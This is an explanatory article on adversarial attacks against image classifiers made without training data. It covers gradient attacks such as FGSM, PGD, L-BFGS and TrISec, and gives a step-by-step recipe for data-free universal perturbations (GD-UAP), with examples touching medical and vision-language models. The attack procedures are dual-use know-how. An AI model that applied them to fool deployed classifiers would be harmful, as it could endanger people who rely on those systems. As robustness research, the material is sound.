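# Adversarial attacks made without the training data, and the similarity measures used to keep them unseen

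## What the attacker has: a trained model, perhaps one image, no training set

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs may label a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit after pixel changes that a driver would hardly notice. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), describes spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters.

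Some attackers have the model and all its training images, while others have only the model. An attack is *data-unaware* if the attacker makes it without the training set, though they may use the one image being attacked. It is *data-free* if the attacker makes the perturbation without any real image from the task.

*ISA4ML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), published in 2019 as *TrISec*, describes a "training data-unaware" attack. The attack uses the trained network's gradients to change an image of a traffic sign, and two similarity measures, correlation and structural similarity, to keep the change from being noticed.

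### From pixels to a label, and back

To a computer, a grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as a function F that takes such a list, x, with every value between 0 and 1, and returns one number for each class. In between lie the layers of the network. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a matrix of weights, adds constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities:

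P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

S_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label changes exactly when another class's logit overtakes the leading one.

Training sets the weights. The developer runs labelled images through the network and measures the error with a loss, a number that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct class falls. The developer then makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss over the training set. Backpropagation determines the direction of each adjustment by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight.

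The same calculation can go one step further back, to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to generate pictures typical of a class, by adjusting an image until the class score was high while keeping the trained weights fixed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe earlier attacks on classifiers in similar terms, with the attacker using the gradients that would normally update the network to update the input instead. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels is the *input gradient*. For each pixel, it gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel becomes slightly brighter.

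A very small network shows why this step needs no training data. Papernot and colleagues use one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum z through the function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They trained it on 1,000 samples to compute the logical AND of its inputs. By the chain rule, the derivative of the trained network's output with respect to its second input is

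∂F/∂x₂ = φ′(z_o) · [w₃₁ · φ′(z₁) · w₁₂ + w₃₂ · φ′(z₂) · w₂₂]

where z₁, z₂ and z_o are the sums that arrive at the two hidden neurons and the output neuron, and each w is a weight. Everything on the right is either a weight or a number that anyone can compute by running the input through the network. The 1,000 samples fixed the weights and appear nowhere else. A deep image classifier has a far longer formula with the same ingredients. The loss also calls for a class label, but the attacker can supply that by looking at the picture or by taking the model's own answer.

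Training a model, then, needs the training set. Attacking one image needs only the model and that image.

### Which wrong answer, and how large a change

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the class the attacker chose. Papernot and colleagues add a weaker goal, confidence reduction, which lowers the label's probability but may leave the label unchanged.

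Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful than targeted ones, because an attacker can always run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the result that needed the smallest change. The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on how the target is chosen, so they report three figures, for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. The easiest-class figure can overstate how well an attack works. If a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the attack counts as succeeding on the other 20% without changing them.

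The perturbation δ is the difference between the attacked image and the original. Three measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- L0 counts the pixels that change.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

L0, L2 and L∞ can rank the same two perturbations very differently. In a 32 × 32 grey-scale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three measures. Shifting all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives an L0 of 1,024, an L2 of almost 1 and an L∞ of 0.031. The L2 values are nearly the same, although the first change is a white dot and the second is a faint grain over the whole picture.

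Most attacks on photographs limit L∞. Researchers usually write this limit, the budget ε, as a fraction of 255 because common image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Even a budget of 1/255 can be enough. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also warn that none of the three norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, which is why some attacks add a further check such as structural similarity.

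### Access to the model

The terms *white-box* and *black-box* describe what the attacker knows about the model, but authors define them differently. For Carlini and Wagner, a white-box attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters. Yuan and colleagues add the training data, as do Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), a catalogue of AI policies, lists the taxonomy's March 2025 edition.

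At the other end, a *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of *gray-box* attacks between the two, and one of their examples is an attacker who knows "the model and its parameters but not the training data".

TrISec is therefore white-box under Carlini and Wagner's definition and gray-box under NIST's. The gray-box label suggests a weaker attacker, which is misleading for attacks on a single image, since having the training set would not change the input gradient. Carlini and Wagner's definition suits such attacks better because it is based on what the calculation uses.

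Papernot and colleagues had already separated the two kinds of knowledge in 2015. They ranked attackers, roughly from strongest to weakest, by what each could obtain:

1. the training data and the full network;
2. the network with its weights, but no training data;
3. a substitute dataset drawn from the same distribution, but no knowledge of the network;
4. the ability to submit chosen inputs and observe the outputs;
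5. a collection of input and output pairs that the attacker cannot choose.

Their own attack belongs to the second level. According to a footnote, the algorithm relies on the trained parameters and does not require knowledge of the training dataset.

An attacker without the weights has two main options. The first is to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, which needs no training data. Yuan and colleagues describe one such method, Zeroth Order Optimization, which queries the model with one pixel value slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and compares the two outputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so one complete estimate would take 301,056 queries. The method picks values at random instead of working through them all. The second option is to attack a *surrogate model*, a different network that the attacker does hold, in the hope that the same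 perturbation also works on the real one. Access to the model and access to data are separate, so a description of an attack should state both.

### Four levels of access to data

Suppose that the attacker has the weights. What further data make possible is mainly a perturbation that works on more than one image.

With the full training set, an attacker can search for a single δ that does the most damage on average. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) contains a recent case, an attack on networks that control a surgical robot from camera images. The attacker computes

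δ = argmin (1/|D|) Σ L_attack, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D is the training dataset, the sum runs over all the images in it, and L_attack is a loss that is low when the robot misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. All the computation takes place before the robot goes into use. Afterwards the attacker adds the same δ to every camera frame.

A sample of images from the same source can be enough for a similar result. Yuan and colleagues describe the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which needed only a small part of the dataset. The attacker builds it by going from image to image, each time adding the smallest further change that alters the image's label.

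An attacker who has only the model and the image under attack can compute the input gradient for that image and use it to make a perturbation specific to that image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step.

An attacker with no real images must put something else through the network. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses random noise or jigsaw-like patterns in place of photographs. It applies an attacker's technique to protect pictures, adding a perturbation that spoils attempts to edit them with a generative model. The paper reports that the method still works without real images, but that real training data can make the effect stronger and more consistent.

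| Data the attacker holds | What the attacker can compute from the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | One perturbation tuned to the average over all training images | Offline dataset attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* |
| Other images from the same source | One perturbation for many images, tuned on a sample | Universal perturbation, as Yuan and colleagues describe it |
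| Only the image under attack | The input gradient at that image, and a perturbation for it alone | Fast gradient sign method |
| No real image | One perturbation for many images, tuned on artificial inputs | Data-free variant in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* |

"Data-unaware" is a weaker condition than "data-free". Every data-free attack is also data-unaware, because an attacker who uses no real images uses no training images. The fast gradient sign method is data-unaware but not data-free, because it can run without the training set but needs an image to perturb.

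This bears on the claim that Khalid and colleagues make for TrISec. They set their method apart from the fast gradient sign method, and from an older method named L-BFGS, on the ground that these require reference samples from the training dataset. Neither does. The perturbation in the fast gradient sign method is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, l))

where J is the loss, x is the image under attack and l is its label. Nothing in the formula requires x to come from the training set, and in practice an attacker would use whatever picture the system is about to classify. With Papernot and colleagues' footnote of 2015 on record as well, the absence of training data was not new in 2018. Whatever TrISec adds has to lie in how it computes and limits the perturbation.

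The second row of the table is a reason to read published work carefully. An attacker who gathers new photographs of German traffic signs could truthfully claim to have attacked a German traffic-sign classifier without its training data, even though the photographs carry much of the same information. Vassilev and colleagues list access to data "distributed identically to the training data" as a separate assumption. An assessor should therefore ask how many images the attacker used and where they came from.

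Having less data doesn't necessarily make the attacker's task harder. An attacker who perturbs one image at a time must obtain that image, run the gradient calculation and deliver the altered version before the system reads it. With a live camera, the attacker must do this for every frame. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, with or without real images, but the same pattern has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen.

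### Published weights, private data

Developers often publish a trained model but withhold its training data, so attackers commonly have the model without the training set. A model whose weights anyone can download is usually called *open-weight*. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an *open-source* model comes with more than its weights, including information about its training data.

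Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured the shift using download records from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. The records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, downloads of open-weight models without such disclosure exceeded those of fully open-source models for the first time. Annotators examined details such as data sources for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. The figures include language models and image generators as well as classifiers, so they show the general trend but not the exact share for image classifiers.

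The largest developers are even more secretive about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose, with five indicators for training data: its size, its mix of languages and subject areas (scored separately), outside access to it, and instructions for replicating it. Eight companies scored on none of the five. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, which all release weights, disclosed the size of their data, but that doesn't give an attacker the images.

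MedSigLIP, for example, is a medical image model that Google created in July 2025 and whose weights it offers for download under its own terms of use. A user supplies an image and several candidate descriptions, and the model scores how well each description fits. Google's sample code uses the model as a classifier, applying softmax to the scores to tell an arm with a rash from an arm without one. Anyone who runs that code can also backpropagate from the probabilities to the pixels.

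Google trained the model on a combination of public collections, such as the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, and private ones. The private data include CT and MRI studies from a network of US radiology clinics, skin images from Colombia and Australia, and tissue slides from a European biobank. An outsider could not reassemble this training set, but would not need it to attack the model's reading of one X-ray.

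Meta's DINOv3 is a more general case. For the largest part of its training set, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, selected 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. They released the resulting family of models. Another 10% of the training batches contained only images from ImageNet-1k, a standard public dataset. As with MedSigLIP, an outsider can get part of the training data but not the rest, so real attackers will often fall between the first two rows of the table.

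An attacker who has the published weights of DINOv3 or MedSigLIP may still lack some of the weights in a deployed system, such as one in a hospital. DINOv3 turns an image into a list of features, so a developer who wants a classifier has to add a layer that maps those features to classes. Google expects developers to adapt and validate MedSigLIP before any medical use. The attacker can use the published model as a surrogate, and perturbations often carry over from one model to another, as Carlini and Wagner note, but a success rate measured on the published weights is no substitute for a test on the deployed system.

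## Perturbing one given image with the model's gradients

### A linear example

The simplest model to attack is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

The classifier labels an image A if the score s is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose the input is a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the image scores 0.5, the classifier labels it A.

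An attacker who wants the answer B lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change takes 0.01ε off the score. Together they take off 3,072 × 0.01 × ε = 30.72ε, so the score reaches zero at

ε = 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0163

This is about 4/255. In whole brightness levels, a change of 4 leaves the score just above zero (0.018), and a change of 5 flips the label. The calculation assumes that every pixel can change by the full amount without going past black or white.

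*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score moves by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. If a 224 × 224 colour image had weights of the same size and the same score, a change of 0.00033 to each value would be enough, which is less than a tenth of one brightness level.

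Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel. If the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by 0.01 × 0.0163 × √3072, or about 0.009, which is 55 times too little.

The attacker has used only the weights and the score of one image. For a linear model, the weights alone determine the direction of the change, and the image determines only its size.

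Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the method raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is exact for linear classifiers like this one, so no other perturbation within the budget does more damage.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the input gradient can stand in for one. Write g for the gradient of the loss J at the image x. For a small perturbation δ,

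J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), δ = ε · sign(g). Its inputs are the network, the image, a label and ε, and it requires one backpropagation.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. They took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

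Later measurements count against the strict form of that explanation. Many networks divide the space of inputs into patches and apply a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different patches, and that the network is significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The attack still works, but the gradient at x becomes a poorer guide as the image moves away from x. An attacker can correct for this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

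### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a repeated procedure, the basic iterative method:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, l)) ), starting from x₀ = x

Here l is the label and α is the step size, which they set to one brightness level. Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and between black and white. For a budget of 16/255 they took 20 steps.

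They attacked a pre-trained Inception v3 with its weights fixed, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which are separate from its training images. Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved the network's accuracy, but larger budgets up to 32/255 did little further damage. The iterative method did better at budgets below 48/255. For a targeted attack, they took the target from the model's own output, choosing the class to which it gave the lowest probability. They then used the loss for that class and reversed the sign of the step.

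Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the budget. "Projection" is the general name for the clipping step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss.

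The difference between one step and many is clearest on defended networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images, a defence called adversarial training. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% of images perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and 45.8% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

Adversarial training does use the training set, which can make PGD look as if it needs one too. The developer solves

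min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, l) ]

where θ stands for the weights. Only the outer part, the choice of weights, requires the training images. An attacker solves the inner part for one image with θ already fixed.

A perturbation budget close to the one in the linear example can sharply reduce the accuracy of a much larger network, even one that has had adversarial training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied adversarial training to 36 ImageNet models. The accuracy of one of them, DenseNet121, fell from 63.5% on clean images to 13.3% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

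*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L∞ robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies PGD to the image input of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer written questions about pictures.

A known weakness of PGD is that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log P_l, which depends only on P_l, the probability of the correct class. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two perturbations of one image. The first reached a loss of 1.196 but failed, because the correct class still had a probability of 30% and the best wrong class only 20%. The second had a lower loss, 1.057, but succeeded, because the correct class had 35% and a wrong class had 57%. The paper reports such failures at a rate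 of 1.5% to 3%. Its attack also raises the probability of the leading wrong class. Against an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 58.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.6% for PGD.

### L-BFGS: searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it. An older attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimise

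c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where l is now the target class. They use L-BFGS, a general optimisation algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The constant c sets how heavily the size of δ counts against the loss. The attacker repeats the minimisation for different values of c and, as Carlini and Wagner describe it, keeps the one that gives the closest successful image. (Szegedy and colleagues ask for the smallest c that works. This must be a slip, since a small c permits a large perturbation.)

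This method takes as inputs the network with its loss function, one image and a target class. It made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label a variety of pictures as ostriches.

### TrISec's first stage

The attack of Khalid and colleagues also aims at a chosen answer. The attacker picks a target distribution y, which gives a probability for every class, for example 1 for "60 km/h" and 0 for all the others. Let a_j be the probability that the network f assigns to class j when it receives x + δ. The first stage minimises

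C = Σ_j (a_j − y_j)²

by backpropagating from C to the image, changing the image and repeating until C is at most 0.0025.

That threshold guarantees a confident answer. No term in the sum can be negative, so the target class's term is also at most 0.0025. With y = 1 for the target class t, this means (1 − a_t)² ≤ 0.0025, and therefore a_t ≥ 0.95. With a softer target, such as y = 0.8, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 0.75.

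TrISec therefore requires much more than a changed label, and this usually takes a larger perturbation. If the linear classifier above turns its score into two probabilities with softmax, class B must reach about 0.965, because with two classes the same error enters the sum twice. The score must then fall from 0.5 to about −3.3, which requires changing each pixel by 0.124, or 32/255. That is nearly eight times the change that flips the label, although the ratio would be smaller for an image that started with a higher score. This stage does not limit the size of δ, which is left to the similarity checks that follow.

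The published derivative contains a slip. Differentiating C with respect to one class's probability gives

∂C/∂a_j = 2(a_j − y_j)

Equation 5 of the 2019 version instead adds up the differences a_j − y_j over all classes. Since the probabilities in a and in y each add up to 1, this sum is always zero. For example, if the network gives "stop" 0.9 and "60 km/h" 0.1, and the target is 0 and 1, the differences are 0.9 and −0.9, which cancel, although C is 1.62 and the correct derivatives are 1.8 and −1.8. An attack that followed equation 5 as written would never change the image. The published images do change, so the code presumably used a working gradient. In the 2018 version, the cost itself adds plain differences over five classes, so positive and negative errors can cancel there too.

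For pixel i, the complete derivative is

∂C/∂xᵢ = Σ_j 2(a_j − y_j) · ∂a_j/∂xᵢ

As with the other attacks, the attacker can compute every term from the weights and the image.

The squared cost C has a very small gradient when the network assigns the original label a probability near 1. If the original class has a probability of 0.999 and the target class 0.001, the derivative of C with respect to the target's logit is only about −0.004. For cross-entropy with the same target it is −0.999, about 250 times larger. An attack that moves the image in proportion to the gradient of C would therefore start very slowly. FGSM and PGD avoid this problem because they use only the gradient's sign.

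### Do the earlier attacks need reference samples?

Khalid and colleagues apply their claim about "reference sample/s from the training dataset" to L-BFGS, FGSM and the 2015 attack by Papernot and colleagues, although a footnote in the Papernot paper contradicts the claim.

L-BFGS, FGSM, PGD and TrISec all start from the trained network and the image under attack. Their other inputs are as follows:

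| Attack | Desired or original answer | Settings | Backpropagations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Target class | Range of c to search | Many, for each value of c |
| FGSM | Original label | ε | One |
| PGD | Original label or target class | ε, step size, steps, restarts | One per step |
| TrISec, first stage | Target distribution | Stopping cost of 0.0025 | One per step |

None of these attacks takes the training set as an input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows the same for a much wider range. It compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, giving each one an image, its label and the model. It scored the attacks by how close they came to the smallest perturbations that any of them found, with 100 as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, FGSM scored 62.9, among the five worst, and a targeted attack derived from PGD came first with 97.6.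 Both had the same data, so the difference in their scores comes from how they search.

The early experiments already included images from outside the training set: Goodfellow and colleagues used test sets, and Kurakin and colleagues used validation images.

The misunderstanding has two possible sources. Szegedy and colleagues reported how much distortion reduced accuracy on the MNIST training set to zero, but they used the training images only as the pictures to attack. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents the software Khalid and colleagues used for their comparisons, describes FGSM as working around a "training point".

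The fairest reading of the claim comes from a remark in the 2018 version that the target's probability distribution can replace a reference image from the training dataset. On this reading, the attacker specifies the desired output as probabilities and does not need a sample picture of the target class, which would be an advantage over an attack that imitates such a picture. L-BFGS, however, needs only the name of the target class, which amounts to a distribution with 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. TrISec modestly extends this by allowing other distributions, such as 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another. The 2018 version also describes its own method as using backpropagation "to optimize the reference image", where "reference image" means the image under attack.

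The claim also makes some sense as a statement about the attacker, since TrISec needs less than white-box knowledge as Yuan and colleagues define it, though FGSM and L-BFGS do too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which the 2018 version cites, had already described an attack that needs even less access. That attack requires only the labels that the model returns, without the training data or the model's internals.

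## Making one perturbation for every image without using any images

L-BFGS, FGSM, PGD and TrISec compute δ for an image that the attacker has. A data-free universal perturbation has to work on most images, and the attacker must compute it without any real images from the task.

### What the images do in the original method

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one small δ can make a classifier mislabel most natural images. As Yuan and colleagues state the problem, the attacker looks for a δ with

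‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − r

where P is the fooling rate over natural images and r is the failure rate the attacker will accept. The original algorithm goes from image to image and stops once δ fools enough of the sample. With a budget of 10/255 it changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet images, depending on the network. Random noise with the same budget changed 8% to 13%.

Each image in the sample gives the attack a label to change and the network a realistic signal to process. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how the original method performs without suitable images. Against GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its fooling rate was 78.5% with training images and 28.2% with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes. With Gaussian noise as the input, the rate was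 10.6%, barely more than that of random noise added without optimisation (10.3%). With no input at all, the method did not converge.

A δ that changes the network's label for noise is therefore almost useless on photographs. A data-free attack needs a goal that does not depend on labels, and most published methods base that goal on the network's inner layers.

### Fast Feature Fool: driving up every layer

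The networks in these experiments are convolutional. A convolution layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture. A function called ReLU then sets all negative responses to zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer.

*Fast Feature Fool*, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists as the earliest data-free method, makes these activations as large as possible. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, minimise

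Loss = −log [ m₁(δ) · m₂(δ) · … · m_K(δ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where m_i(δ) is the mean activation of convolution layer i when the network receives δ alone. The formula contains no image and no label.

The idea is that false activations in one layer make the filters in the next layer respond wrongly. The disturbance builds up through the network until the last layers can no longer identify what is in the image.

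Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the means worked better than adding them. Suppose two layers have mean activations of 10 and 0.1, giving a sum of 10.1 and a product of 1. Two layers at 2 each have a smaller sum, 4, but a larger product, also 4. One layer can therefore make the sum large on its own, but the product stays low until every layer responds. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of terms log m_i, each with derivative 1/m_i, so the layer with the weakest response has the most influence on the next step.

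The method fooled VGG-F, a fairly small network, on 81.6% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the deeper VGG-19 on 43.6%. It took 128 seconds for GoogLeNet, compared with almost four hours for the original method with 10,000 images on the same kind of graphics card. The perturbation made for GoogLeNet changed at least 40% of the labels on each of the four other networks tested.

### GD-UAP step by step

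Mopuri and colleagues then developed this into GD-UAP, short for "generalizable data-free universal adversarial perturbation". They replaced the mean activation with the L2 norm and allowed a stand-in input z. In the notation of Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, the loss is

L(δ) = −E_z Σ_i log ‖A_i(z + δ)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where A_i is the list of activations in layer i and E_z is the average over random inputs z. The procedure is as follows:

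1. Keep the weights of the trained network fixed. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10 on the 0–255 scale, which corresponds to a budget of 10/255.
2. Choose z. An attacker who knows nothing about the data sets z to zero, so the network receives δ alone. An attacker who knows the data range uses Gaussian noise with the same mean as the training images and a spread that puts 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255. Random crops, blurring and rotation add variety.
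3. Run z + δ through the network and record the activations of the convolution layers. In networks made of blocks, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet, the last layer of each block is enough, together with any convolution layers outside the blocks.
4. Compute the loss, backpropagate it to δ and update δ with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1.
5. Clip every value of δ to the range from −10 to 10.
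6. Measure the share of values that have reached the limit. If this share has grown by less than 0.00001 since the previous step, halve δ.
7. Every 200 to 400 steps, add δ to 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset and measure the fooling rate.
8. Stop when the fooling rate no longer improves, and keep the δ that had the highest rate in the recent checks.

(The printed pseudocode has the test in step 8 the wrong way round. As written, the loop would continue only while the fooling rate was lower than at all the recent checks.)

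Step 6 is the saturation check. Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, so a value that keeps moving in one direction crosses from −10 to 10 in about 200 steps. Clipping then cancels every update in that direction. Halving δ preserves its pattern and gives the values room to move again. *Fast Feature Fool* halved δ every 300 steps whether or not it was saturated, which Mopuri and colleagues considered harmful late in a run.

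GD-UAP counts as data-free even though step 7 uses 1,000 photographs, because they come from a different dataset than the training images. For ImageNet networks they came from Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. The attacker doesn't use them to compute the gradient, but does use them to choose which δ to keep. An attacker without any photographs would have to stop after a fixed number of steps, or when the loss levels off. The range version also uses the mean of the training images, which developers usually publish with the weights because users need it to prepare their inputs.

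### How much the data range and real images add

Mopuri and colleagues ran GD-UAP with no data, with the data range, and with training images in place of z. The fooling rates below are percentages of the ImageNet validation images, measured when the attacker has the weights of the attacked network.

| Network | Random noise | GD-UAP, no data | GD-UAP, data range | GD-UAP, training images | Original method, training images |
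|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

The average over the six networks rises from 57.6% with no data to 69.2% with the data range and 81.3% with training images, so noise of the right brightness provides about half the benefit of real images. When z is zero, the network receives values between −10 and 10 during the optimisation. In the attack, δ is added to a photograph with values up to 255, a signal more than ten times as strong. Noise with the right range allows δ to be optimised in the presence of a similarly strong signal.

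The noise also accounts for most of the improvement over *Fast Feature Fool*. With the noise, GD-UAP beat the older method on all five networks, by 14 points on average. Without it, GD-UAP did a little better on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, but a little worse on VGG-16 and VGG-19.

ResNet-152, the deepest network, resisted best. Knowledge of the data range added less than eight points there, while training images added 37.

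The range version averaged a 45% fooling rate against networks whose weights the attacker did not have. The rate depended heavily on the pair of networks. A perturbation made on VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 56% of images, but one made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 on only 27%.

### Why it works

A perturbation δ that produces a strong response alone may not have a strong effect when added to an image x. It would if the layers were linear, because the features of x + δ would then be the features of x plus those of δ. Mopuri and colleagues found that VGG-16 did not behave linearly, since the change δ caused in a photograph's features differed in size from the features of δ alone. But the two sizes were strongly correlated, and GD-UAP relies on that correlation.

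They also measured how far δ shifts the features that enter the last layer of VGG-16, relative to the size of the features themselves. Random noise shifted them by 0.0006, the perturbation made with no data by 0.87, the range version by 1.14 and the version made with training images by 3.17. A change of at most 10 brightness levels per pixel could therefore shift the features by about as much as their own size.

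Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured which of the two inputs determines the answer. They ran the image x, the perturbation δ and the sum x + δ through the network separately, and recorded the full list of logits each time. Then they compared the lists using Pearson's correlation coefficient,

r(U, V) = cov(U, V) / (σ_U · σ_V)

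where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The coefficient is 1 if one list is a rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Here it compares 1,000 class scores, not pixels. If the logits for x + δ correlate more strongly with those for δ than with those for x, the perturbation contributes more to the answer.

They first tried the measure on sums of two photographs. In one case the logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the second photograph and 0.19 with those of the first, and the network gave the sum the second photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs 445 times, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs the sum received a third label, and the two correlations were closer together. The correlation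 is therefore a good indicator of the label when one input clearly dominates, but it doesn't fully explain the network's decision.

Zhang and colleagues then took a universal perturbation made to push VGG-19 towards the class "sea lion" and added it to a photograph. The logits for the combined image followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the logits more than the photograph did, though by a smaller margin. They conclude that universal perturbations are features in their own right, and that "images behave like noise to them".

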